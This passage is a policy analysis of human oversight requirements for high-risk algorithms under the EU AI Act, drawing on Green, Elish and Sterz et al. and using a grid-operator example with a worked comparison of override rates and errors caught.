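In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms' advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies do harm, because they make governments more comfortable using faulty algorithms and let them blame the human overseers.

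Green would shift the burden to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could review the case before the agency went ahead.

The AI Act addresses part of this. It requires human oversight alongside measures on accuracy, data and risk management, and Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met those other requirements. The Commission's view that human involvement does not change a system's classification also removes one reason to add people for show. But Article 13 requires providers to report how accurate the system is, not how accurate people are when they use it. Green wants evidence of how well users catch a system's mistakes, and a provider can report high accuracy for its software without disclosing that users catch hardly any.

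The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish focuses more on what happens after an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident she had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The Tempe crash fits this description fairly well. The NTSB criticised both the operator and Uber, but prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

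A careless reading of Article 14 could have the same effect. AESIA writes that final responsibility for a prediction or decision is "inherent to the people who interact with the high-risk system". Elsewhere in the guide, it assigns responsibility to people at the provider and the organisation using the system, which is fairer. If managers give a grid operator 20 seconds to question a recommendation, she should not carry the same blame as they do.

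Elish's argument implies that investigators should ask what an operator could realistically have done before deciding how much to blame her. It still allows them to blame an operator who watches videos at work, even if her employer was also careless.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. An overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, suitable access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The table applies these conditions to the power grid.

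| Condition | What it means for the grid operator | Where the AI Act covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can refuse a disconnection or stop the software in time | Article 14(4)(d) and (e), and "authority" in Article 26 |
| Epistemic access | She can see and understand what the recommendation depends on | Article 13, and Article 14(4)(a) and (c) |
| Self-control | She is not too tired, rushed or distracted to judge it | Partly, through automation bias in Article 14(4)(b) and "support" in Article 26 |
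| Fitting intentions | She wants to catch errors, and nothing at work pushes her the other way | Not directly |

The Act is strongest on power and information, which a provider can build into a product, and weaker on the conditions that depend on the workplace. If the grid company pays a bonus for avoiding disconnections, its operators have a reason to refuse good recommendations as well as bad ones. No interface can correct for that, and a regulator who inspected only the software would not discover the bonus.

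### What a regulator should test

A regulator could test the interface, the operator, or the result they achieve together. Interface tests are the cheapest. An inspector can check whether the stop control works and whether the screen shows a failed sensor, and the findings apply to every customer. But an operator can fail to notice a legible display, as the crew of Flight 214 did. Testing the operator through an exam or a licence shows what she knows, but not whether she uses that knowledge when an alert arrives during a night shift.

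Only a test of the joint result of operators and software measures whether oversight achieves the purpose of Article 14, and it can reveal problems that a count of overrides would miss. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the operators in each of two control rooms reject 20 in total.

| | Control room A | Control room B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 20 | 1 |
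| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 | 19 |
| Errors that remain | 30 | 68 |

Operators in both rooms override the software 2 per cent of the time, but those in room A prevent 20 errors, while those in room B add 18 to the 50 that the software would have made alone. A regulator who saw only the override rate would think the two groups were equally vigilant.

The main objection to joint tests is that neither company controls the whole result. The provider does not choose the grid company's staff or shifts, and the grid company cannot redesign the screen. Staff also change, so a good result this year may not hold next year. These are reasons to divide the testing. Before selling the software, the provider could test it with people who resemble its future users and publish how many errors they caught and how many correct recommendations they rejected. The grid company could then repeat a smaller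 test with its own operators at their normal workload, including night shifts, and compare its logs with what happened on the grid.

Interface and personnel tests would still help find the cause of a poor result. If experienced operators in several companies miss the same kind of error, the provider probably needs to change the display. If only one company's operators miss it, a regulator should look at their training and workload first.

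Some results will show that the person makes things worse. The operators in room B would need better training or a better display, and if neither helped, the company might do better to let the software act alone within strict limits. If the operators made fewer errors without the software, the company should switch it off. Article 14 as written requires neither comparison, though a regulator could reasonably ask for both before accepting that the oversight is effective.
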